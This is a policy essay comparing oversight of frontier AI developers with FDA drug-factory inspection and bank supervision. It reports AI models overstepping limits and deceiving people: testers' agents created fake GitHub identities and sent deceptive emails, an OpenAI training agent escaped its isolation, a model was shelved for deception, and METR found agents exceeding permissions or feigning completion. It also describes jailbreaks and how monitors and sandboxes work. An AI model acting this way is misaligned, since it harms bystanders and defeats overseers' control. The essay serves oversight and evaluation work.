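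Their joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from November 2024, is old but shows what such a review involves. The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. The US team gave it 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. The UK team used a different set and found the new model ahead on "cybersecurity apprentice" level tasks, solving 36% against 29%. Two competent teams therefore ranked the model differently, and neither ranking means much without the other. The result on safeguards was clearer. With publicly known tricks, the US team could in most cases get the model to answer questions it should have refused.

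The institutes acknowledged that they had worked with limited time and resources, and they did not say whether the model was safe enough to release. The review may have influenced Anthropic in private, but the report came out publicly four weeks after Anthropic had released the model.

More recent tests suggest that outsiders can get deeper access than ordinary users have. In July 2026 the UK institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do if somebody removes its safeguards. But Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate software maintainers there, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the 19 actions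 came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents.

The tests therefore revealed something important about both models, but they harmed people who had no part in the testing. The institute had prepared for the models to be dangerous but had not contained them well enough, so it built new network controls and real-time monitoring. For Mythos 5, at least, the discovery came after Anthropic had first released the model.

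In the United States, it has become uncertain whether results will even be published. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). If those reports are right, CAISI can still warn a developer or another agency, but customers and other researchers cannot learn from its work. Executive Order 14409 doesn't name CAISI. It gives CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a consulting role, while the NSA's director sets and applies the threshold.

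### What the EU asks of outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. The Act itself does not specify whether outsiders must carry out any of the evaluations.

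In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption could matter a good deal, since few organisations have the skills to test a frontier model and several developers may want them in the same month. The developer also picks the evaluators, which makes them less independent than a government institute.

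Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Act's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under its timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

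A developer sends the European Commission a report on its model around the time of release, but does not need the Commission's approval to release it. The Commission can later evaluate the model itself or through experts it appoints, and can require the developer to restrict or recall it. The EU's rule is published and backed by penalties, but most of the Commission's powers under it apply after release.

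### OpenAI's own release gates

A developer's internal checks are not independent oversight, but they can stop a release, which reviews by government testers in the United States and Britain cannot do. Under OpenAI's current system, which the company described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

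Internal safety tests appear to have stopped one release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

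An outsider can verify that GPT-6.1 did not appear in October and that its successor appeared about a month later, but the reason is much harder to check. OpenAI may have held the model back because of the alignment tests alone, or partly because a better model was nearly ready, in which case it lost little by waiting. To tell which, an outsider would need the standard OpenAI had written down before the tests, the results, and the records of the meeting at which managers made the decision. The outsider would also want to know whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 inside the company.

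Even a fully documented refusal to release a model would only partly show how strict the release gate is. Outsiders heard about the model that failed, but the public risk comes from models that pass. It would be most useful to compare GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, preferably with an outside team rerunning some of them on both. If the newer model did much better, the gate probably worked as OpenAI described. If it did only slightly better, someone should ask whether the standard had changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", and the same objection applies to a company's account of its own caution.

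OpenAI shelved a product it had planned to sell within weeks, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than a promise to do so. But it could change its standard at any time, and no outside reviewer in the United States would have the authority to object.

### The case against compulsory review

Several members of Congress want firmer oversight. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review and penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian-led framework. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (CyberScoop, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, 2026). The administration has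 been wary. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulation that month, citing competition with China (Starks, *National cyber director*, 2026).

The most familiar objection is delay. Thirty days is far less than a rejected drug typically waits, but it is a quarter of the time a model has if it stays competitive for four months. Developers can prepare for launch during some of the wait, though less of it if reviewers insist on a nearly finished model. The June suspension also counts against the objection. Anthropic had an hour and a half to comply, and its customers lost access for up to 18 days. A scheduled review would have been much easier to plan around, although nobody can say whether it would have prevented the suspension.

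A second worry is secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, complained about "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Reviewers have a fair reason to keep some material secret, because a developer can train a model to pass a test it has seen, and a benchmark for hacking may contain working attacks. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. Protect Democracy is asking for the framework's text, the participants, the terms, and the criteria for access, not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. A law that made review compulsory could require publication of everything it is asking for, so the present secrecy is a stronger argument against the current framework than against compulsory review.

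Political misuse is a more serious danger. An official who can hold up a model can reward friendly companies and punish critical ones, and Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that this administration has done both. The charge of retaliation has some support. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California found in August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech when it designated the company a supply-chain risk. But a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law in September, so the courts have not settled the dispute.

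Keeping review voluntary offers little protection against this kind of misuse. The June directive did not depend on the framework, and Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A compulsory review with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would give a company grounds to challenge a decision in court. It would also give officials a permanent legal power to block releases, and a government willing to ignore the criteria could do more harm with that power than without it. Trahan would address this risk by placing reviews in a civilian agency, where people can see and question the work.

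Compulsory review may also favour large firms, which have lawyers and security staff to deal with reviewers and can absorb a month without revenue more easily than a start-up can. Some of that advantage already exists under the voluntary system. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), Stan reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework. Smaller companies told Nolan that customers might drift towards "government-approved" closed models. A clear capability threshold would spare most small developers a review, but while the threshold stays classified, a growing company cannot tell how close it is to reaching it.

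The objection about models released abroad is the hardest to answer. A US law could bind foreign companies that sell access to American customers, as the EU's AI Act already binds American companies that sell in Europe, but it could not stop anyone from downloading weights published by a developer in China. If Chinese open-weight models are nearly as capable as the American models under review, attackers can use those instead, and the review mainly delays people who follow the rules.

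Supporters can reply that the review period gives trusted partners time to use the model to find and repair flaws in hospitals, banks and power grids before attackers have a model as capable. This works only as long as the reviewed models stay ahead of those anyone can download and the partners make their repairs in time.

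## How drug factories and banks are inspected, and whether it works

A review before release ends when the product goes on sale. A drug factory can lose its best technicians the following month, and a bank can nearly triple in size in two years. Governments therefore inspect both for as long as they operate, and Shneiderman used these inspections as models for continuous monitoring. American inspectors have done this work for decades, with some conspicuous failures, so there is a fair amount of evidence about when it works.

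### A drug plant inspection from start to finish

More than 4,000 factories make drugs for the US market, most of them abroad, and the FDA cannot inspect them all every year. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how the FDA chooses. Its drug centre ranks the factories using a model that estimates risk from factors such as the type of drug, past violations and the time since the last visit. The office that employs the investigators estimates how many inspections they can do, and the centre bases its requests on that number. In the 2019 fiscal year, investigators carried out about 1,700 inspections, while the FDA's catalogue listed about 4,200 factories. Some of those inspections were part of approving a new drug, and others followed up a complaint or an earlier violation. The rest were routine "surveillance"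 inspections, and a factory may go years between them.

On arrival, the investigators show their credentials and hand over a written notice of inspection. US law lets them enter at reasonable times and examine equipment, materials and records, and a domestic company that refuses them commits a crime. They have no such power abroad, but since 2012 the FDA has been able to treat drugs from a factory that delays or refuses an inspection as adulterated, which allows it to keep those drugs out of the United States.

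Investigators may take samples for an FDA laboratory, but sampling alone would miss many problems. The standard sterility test for a large batch of injections uses about 20 containers. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of passing because all 20 containers are clean. Investigators therefore spend most of their time examining how the factory works. They watch production, question staff, and trace individual batches through the paperwork to check that the dates, quantities and test results agree.

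At the closing meeting, the investigators give managers a list of the problems they observed, known as Form 483. The company normally has 15 working days to reply. The FDA then puts the inspection in one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the investigators found nothing significant. "Voluntary action indicated" means they found deficiencies but the FDA leaves the company to correct them. "Official action indicated" means the deficiencies were serious enough for the agency to act.

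In 2019, 13% of FDA drug factory inspections received the most serious classification. The share rose to 30% in 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most routine visits and investigators mainly visited factories where they already suspected problems. The number of inspections with that classification did not rise, so the higher share reflects which factories the FDA visited more than how well drug companies were complying.

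When an inspection finds serious problems, the FDA can send a warning letter, which it publishes. If the factory is abroad, the agency can also issue an import alert that lets border officials detain its products without testing them. It can ask a US court to seize products or order a company to stop making them.

Even a sensible ranking of risks can leave dangerous factories uninspected. In December 2022, the FDA began investigating an outbreak of drug-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops. The infections eventually killed four people and blinded others. Investigators then visited the factory in southern India and found that it had failed to follow procedures for preventing contamination. The FDA had never inspected it before, and some over-the-counter drugs can be sold without the approval that might have prompted an inspection.

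### What changes when a factory knows the date

GAO found in December 2019 that FDA inspections in the United States were almost always unannounced, while foreign factories received up to 12 weeks' notice. In 12 weeks a company can clean the building, rehearse its staff and tidy its records, though it probably cannot replace a badly designed ventilation system. An announced visit can still find faults in the building, but it is a poor way to learn how people normally work. FDA investigators abroad have also generally relied on the factory for translation.

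On 6 May 2025, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). The FDA said it conducts about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year, covering food and other products as well as drugs. It reported finding serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, despite the advance warning given to foreign facilities. It also promised to clarify when its investigators should refuse hotels and transport from the companies they inspect.

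The FDA's comparison does not show how much surprise matters, because foreign factories may be worse or the FDA may choose them for inspection more selectively. A better test would inspect similar factories in the same country with and without notice, and the FDA has been trying to do this in India and China since March 2022, in a pilot that Congress ordered, as RAPS reported. The FDA plans about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections, and counts those with up to 72 hours' notice as unannounced. By May 2024, investigators had started 110 unannounced and 32 announced inspections, and officials expected the full evaluation to take several years.

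The pilot's results may be hard to interpret because, for safety, the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit, whereas most foreign inspections used to have one. If those visits find more violations, the second investigator may be part of the reason. An earlier trial in India, in 2014 and 2015, suggested a large effect. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections with the most serious result rose by almost 60%, but the FDA ended that trial without a formal evaluation.

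Surprise is also of little use without enough investigators. These are GAO's counts of drug factories and inspections, by fiscal year:

| Location | Factories subject to inspection, January 2024 | Inspections, 2019 | Inspections, 2023 | 2023 inspections per 100 factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 444 | 22 |
| India | 592 | 305 | 212 | 36 |
| China | 487 | 167 | 90 | 18 |
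| Other countries | 1,684 | 505 | 319 | 19 |

At the 2023 rate, the average factory in China would wait more than five years for an FDA inspection. The figure for other countries overstates the problem, because the FDA can accept inspections by European regulators in place of its own.

The FDA told GAO that a shortage of experienced staff was limiting its inspections. From October 2021 to June 2024, it hired 105 investigators into its main pool of about 230 positions and lost 105. New recruits can inspect only domestic factories until they gain experience, so replacing a veteran with a recruit leaves the agency less able to inspect foreign factories for some time. In June 2024, seven of its nine investigator posts in China were vacant. The FDA expanded unannounced foreign inspections in 2025, soon after further staff cuts that unnamed FDA officials said had made it harder for inspection teams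 to keep up (Daily Intake, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*, 2025).

### Ranbaxy's records

The case of Ranbaxy, once India's largest drug maker, shows how much inspections depend on honest records. In 2004 one of its managers, Dinesh Thakur, gathered evidence that the company had invented test data to win approval for its generic drugs. He resigned and in 2005 wrote to the FDA. Investigators visited the company's factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India in early 2006, and in September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from that factory and another at Dewas. In May 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

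Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, in which a company stores a drug under set conditions and tests it every few months to find out how long it lasts. The US Department of Justice announced at the time of the plea that Ranbaxy had run some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported. It had run others on the same day or within a few days of each other instead of months apart. It had also kept some samples in a refrigerator, where drugs tend to last longer, without telling the FDA.

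An investigator who reads only the finished report can't notice any of this, because the report looks normal. But a real test leaves other traces. The laboratory instrument records when it ran, the storage chamber has a temperature log, and the technician has to be at work that day. To deceive an investigator who compares these records, a company has to falsify all of them consistently, which is much harder than typing a false date.

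In January 2014, after Ranbaxy's plea, the FDA banned products from another of the company's factories, at Toansa. Investigators had found that staff there retested failing materials until they passed and did not report the failures.

The FDA eventually caught Ranbaxy, but it needed an insider to tell it where to look. Patients kept taking the drugs for the three years between Thakur's first message and the import ban.

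### How supervisors watch a bank

Most US banks receive a full examination every 12 or 18 months, and the largest also have dedicated supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, has long kept resident examiners at the biggest of them, and the Federal Reserve assigns a team to each bank with assets of $100 billion or more. According to the Federal Reserve, these teams meet managers regularly, read the bank's internal risk reports and talk to its other supervisors. They also take part in "horizontal" examinations, in which supervisors ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers.

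A permanent team learns far more about a company than inspectors can in a week-long visit, but it may also begin to see things as the company's managers do. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for an internal review and found that supervisors there had often deferred too much to the banks.

Under the CAMELS system, examiners rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give each bank an overall rating, which they reach by judgement rather than by averaging. Banks may not publish these ratings. Secrecy makes sense because news of a bad rating could start a run, but without the ratings depositors and researchers cannot easily tell whether supervisors are doing their job.

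When examiners find a specific problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which requires the bank to fix it, or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent. A bank that does not respond may have to sign a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement to fix the problem. Beyond that, regulators can impose a formal order (normally public), fine the bank or remove its managers. Each step requires more evidence and the agreement of more people than the last.

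### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, mostly on deposits from technology companies. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds and needed to raise capital. The next day, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's bank regulator closed the bank that day.

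The Federal Reserve, which had been SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own conduct in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The Federal Reserve concluded in the review's *Key Takeaways* that supervisors had missed how vulnerable the bank was and, when they did find problems, had not made sure the bank fixed them quickly enough.

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, or 35 counting four on consumer protection that the review left out of its list. That was about three times as many as similar banks had, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Twelve of the 31 were classed as urgent. But about half of the 31 concerned computer systems, data and suppliers, while six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest rates. The total is therefore a poor measure of how well supervisors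 understood the danger that brought the bank down.

Supervisors noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest rate risk during their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They rated the bank's liquidity as strong every year from 2017 to 2021. They planned to lower its rating for market risk, but the bank failed before they did.

Much of the delay came from how the Federal Reserve organised its work. SVB moved from the regional programme to the large-bank programme in February 2021, when its assets passed $100 billion. The large-bank team was not ready for it, and supervisors had hesitated to prepare the bank early because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards to smaller banks. The hours supervisors spent on SVB had fallen from 2017 to 2019, even though the bank was growing quickly.

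In late 2021 the new team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient but decided it lacked the evidence, partly because the previous team had called the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. Supervisors issued the lower rating in August 2022. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, this normally leads to a memorandum of understanding, and supervisors began to draft one. It was still a draft when the bank failed, almost seven months after the lower rating.

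Supervisors had plenty of information by then. On 1 December 2022, the team sent senior officials a memo warning that liquidity was the bank's greatest weakness in a recession. Customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the team warned that selling bonds to cover further withdrawals would force the bank to take large losses, which is close to what happened in March.

The Board in Washington grades each regional Reserve Bank's supervision. For 2022, it rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's oversight of large banks as "Strong", its top grade. Staff from the Board had taken part in the decisions about SVB that they were grading.

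Nobody pushed harder, possibly because of pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. Staff described this pressure in the 2023 review, but no written policy required either, and the evidence comes largely from interviews with people who had a reason to explain their own inaction.

A second review explains SVB's failure differently. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, commissioned it from the consulting firm Starling and announced its first results in September 2026. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, Starling blamed a culture of risk aversion and scattered decision-making among supervisors, and rejected deregulation as a cause. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary report as an assessment of three earlier government reviews,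 so the report mainly reinterprets existing evidence.

Neither review was fully independent. The Federal Reserve's own staff produced Barr's, which criticized the policies of the previous vice chair, Randal Quarles. Members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Quarles and that Bowman had voted for his 2019 changes. The two explanations may be compatible, since staff who expect their superiors to demand more proof have good reason to become cautious. The two reviews agree on the central fact that supervisors saw serious weaknesses and did not force the bank to fix them.

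### The new approach to bank supervision

Since late 2025, US regulators have told examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. The Federal Reserve (2025) released its new principles that November, and *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) extended them the following April. Federal Reserve examiners can now issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) over safety and soundness only for a deficiency that has caused significant harm to a bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm". An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, which the memo defines as substantially higher than significant.

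Guynn and Williams also told examiners to rely on a bank's own internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless those auditors are ineffective or have not checked the fix. Examiners should no longer wait to see whether the fix lasts. Horizontal reviews of large banks now need special approval. If a bank finds a deficiency itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will normally make a non-binding observation instead of issuing an MRA.

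The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) put similar limits into a binding rule. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) allows examiners to issue an MRA only for a violation of banking law or for an imprudent practice that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Both agencies have also cut their workforces significantly since early 2025, according to National Mortgage News' *Bank prudential regulators Senate testimony*.

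*Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026) reports a proposal to reshape the CAMELS ratings. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve will divide its supervision into five regions, each under one leader, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

The new principles might have helped supervisors deal with SVB's interest-rate risk. One of their tests for significant harm is whether a loss would leave a bank less than well capitalised, with its assets counted at current value. At the end of 2022, SVB had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it meant to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity, so supervisors could have met the test easily. A single leader for each region might also have finished that memorandum sooner.

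Other changes would probably have made things worse. In August 2022, SVB scored 2 on every part of its CAMELS rating except management, where it scored 3, and supervisors lowered the overall rating to 3. Examiners are now told not to give management more weight than the other parts, which would have made that downgrade harder to justify. Supervisors concluded only in 2022 that SVB's internal audit was ineffective. Under the new principles, they would have been expected until then to accept internal audit's word that problems had been fixed. A higher size threshold would also have kept the bank in the lighter programme for longer.

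The Federal Reserve had already raised its size threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in 2018, and by its own account this delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years.

### What the studies measure

Famous cases make inspection look worse than it is. SVB and Ranbaxy are famous because inspection failed there, while people rarely write reviews of a bank that stayed open because an examiner made it sell some bonds in time. Simple statistics can mislead in the same direction, because inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, so the places they visit may have more accidents than the places they don't.

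Random selection removes this problem. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compares 409 businesses in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency inspected at random with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or the chance of staying in business.

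This is the strongest evidence that an inspection can change what a company does as well as record it. The effect is useful but modest, and the study cannot show how much of it came from fear of a fine and how much from advice managers received during the visit. Injuries are also easier to measure than the risk of a bank failure.

Choosing the right places to inspect may matter as much as inspecting at all. The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, and that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect. The result supports the FDA's practice of ranking factories by risk, provided its model predicts risk well.

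No regulator assigns bank supervision at random, so researchers have had to rely on differences in supervision that arise from where banks are located. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) compares banks that rank among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with banks of similar size and risk that rank lower in other districts. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district, so the first group gets more attention. Those banks held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in downturns, and they were no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

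John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden weakening of bank supervision in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff chose not to move, and the number of examinations fell. The associations under that office then took more risks than comparable institutions elsewhere, and more of them failed. The oil price collapse that hit the region a few years later makes it harder to say how many of the failures came from weak supervision, but it cannot explain the risks that the associations took before it happened.

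Together, these two studies are fairly good evidence that more supervision makes banks safer. They don't settle whether examiners spend their time on the right things, which is the question Bowman's changes raise.

Inspection quality also varies with the inspector's schedule. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) examined about 12,000 food safety inspections in three US states. Inspectors reported fewer violations as they spent more hours inspecting, and fewer still when a visit might keep them past their usual finishing time. They reported more after visiting a place with poor results, presumably because it had made them more alert. The paper estimated that inspectors would report 11% more violations if managers removed the effects of tiredness and late finishes and doubled the effect of that alertness. A clean report from late in an inspector's day is therefore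 somewhat weaker evidence than one from early in the day.

### The conditions for a useful inspection

Inspectors need a legal right to enter, and companies need to have something to lose if they refuse. In the FDA's pilot in India, staff at one factory told investigators that it was not ready for an inspection, and the investigators went to another factory the next day. The first factory was already under an import alert, so it had little to lose by turning them away.

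Unannounced inspections plausibly work better than announced ones, but their advantage has been measured less well than one might expect after years of debate. The case for them is strongest where a company can quickly hide a fault, such as one in its records or working habits. A permanent team of inspectors at a bank gives up almost all surprise and relies instead on knowing the bank well enough to notice changes.

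Trained staff are harder to obtain than legal powers. Congress can order unannounced inspections in one spending bill, but the FDA has to train new investigators before sending them abroad. Banking has the same difficulty. From 2016 to 2022, the assets of US banks grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%, and most of the examiners who covered Silicon Valley Bank during its fast growth came from a pool that dealt with smaller, simpler banks.

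Inspectors also need to be able to check a company's records against evidence the company did not write for them, such as an instrument's log or a supplier's invoices. Even then, they may need a tip from an insider to know which records to compare. A company that chooses and pays its own inspector creates a further problem, which researchers have tested in an experiment with factory auditors in India.

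The last requirement is a timely penalty. SVB's supervisors had a right of entry, a full-time team and plenty of records, but lacked only the will or the authority to make the bank act. The FDA has a related difficulty with factories that patients depend on. ProPublica's *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (2025) reported that since 2013 the agency had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on the factories that made them, largely to avoid shortages. Each exemption may have been reasonable, since a drug of uncertain quality can be better than none. But a manufacturer has less reason to fear inspectors if it knows the country cannot do without its product.

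## Continuous monitoring of AI developers and their systems

No US federal law lets an inspector enter an AI developer's offices and demand its records, as FDA investigators can at a drug factory. AI developers also don't have permanent teams of outside examiners, as the largest banks do. The nearest equivalents are a few visits and assessments that developers agreed to, the most thorough of which took place in 2026. They show roughly what an inspector could examine and where the work becomes difficult.

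### What an inspector would examine

Training runs need inspecting before any customer uses the model, because a model in training has not finished its safety training and may take huge numbers of actions that nobody reads one by one. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on search tasks got past its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. An inspector would ask which networks a training run can reach, who is allowed to stop it, and what staff did about earlier warnings.

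OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. An inspector could check these documents against the run's logs. The inspector could also compare the developer's list of runs with the computing time it used, because a run missing from the list would still have used computing time.

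Monitoring also covers unreleased models that staff already use. When OpenAI moves a model from isolated research to ordinary staff use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after seeing kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. An inspector would want a list of every model in internal use, with the date its use began and what it was permitted to access.

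Safeguards include the filters that block dangerous requests and the sandboxes, or closed computing environments, meant to contain an agent. An inspector should test these as well as read about them. For models already on sale, the inspector would need a record of changes, such as updates, new tools and longer periods of unattended work. The inspector could then compare each change with what the developer had tested.

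The monitoring records show how people respond when something goes wrong. In the September case, OpenAI's monitors noticed the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. Someone who knew only that the monitor had worked would have missed this delay. Inspectors also need to examine the incident log. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, and an inspector with the full internal log could ask why other cases did not become reports.

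Finally, an inspector should interview staff without their managers present. Ranbaxy's false records looked normal until an insider told the FDA where to look. An engineer at an AI company may likewise know that a monitor was switched off for a week or that a test was cut short to meet a deadline.

### Four ways to organise inspection

A supervisor could place inspectors permanently inside a developer, assess the whole company at intervals, receive data from it automatically, or test its public models from outside.

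| Design | What the overseer can see | Main weakness | Nearest thing tried for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Almost everything, including daily habits | They may come to think like the company | Three-week visits to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Periodic assessment of the whole company | Models, records and staff at one time | Long gaps between assessments | METR's Frontier Risk Report |
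| Automatic data feed | Whatever the developer's systems measure | The developer's blind spots carry over | No public example at a frontier developer |
| Outside testing of public models | Behaviour of released models | Internal use and training stay hidden | Many tests by researchers and institutes |

Resident inspectors would learn the most, but they would be at risk of deferring too much to the developers, a problem David Beim found among the New York Fed's bank supervisors. Cost is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because there are few frontier developers. A dozen inspectors at each of ten companies would be 120 people, about half the FDA's main pool of drug investigators. Recruiting inspectors would be harder than paying for them, because the developers would be trying to hire the same people.

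A periodic assessment needs fewer people and can compare several companies by the same method. It also covers what a review of one model leaves out, such as how a company's monitors work across all its models.

With a data feed, a supervisor could see each day how much computing every training run had used, which model versions were in service, and how many alerts staff had left open. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the fact is a poor way to manage the risk from AI agents, which is a reason to want information this quickly. Regulators usually expect a company to foresee its risks, put controls in place and correct them after a failure. But an agent chooses its own means of reaching a goal, so the company may not foresee what it will do.

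But a feed contains only what the developer's instruments record. If a developer narrows its definition of an alert, the number of alerts falls and the supervisor sees an apparent improvement. A developer's feed would also omit much of what happens at the companies that build products on its models. A feed is probably best used to decide where to send inspectors, much as the FDA uses its risk model to choose which factories to inspect.

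Outside testing is the easiest form of monitoring to start. Researchers can ask a public model the same questions every day and notice when its behaviour changes, even if the developer has not announced an update. They can also test safeguards in products. *Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, July 2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic in which Apollo, an evaluator of frontier models, tested the feature that decides whether an agent may take its next action. This kind of testing could not have found the failures that led OpenAI to pause its unreleased model.

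### METR's assessment of four companies

METR (2025) planned to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI systems across each company as a whole. It published the first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, covering February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. METR could also read the models' chains of thought. The evidence included METR's own tests, incidents companies had reported privately, and information about their monitoring.

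METR asked whether agents inside the companies could cause serious harm on purpose, whether they might try, and whether anyone would stop them. It found that agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

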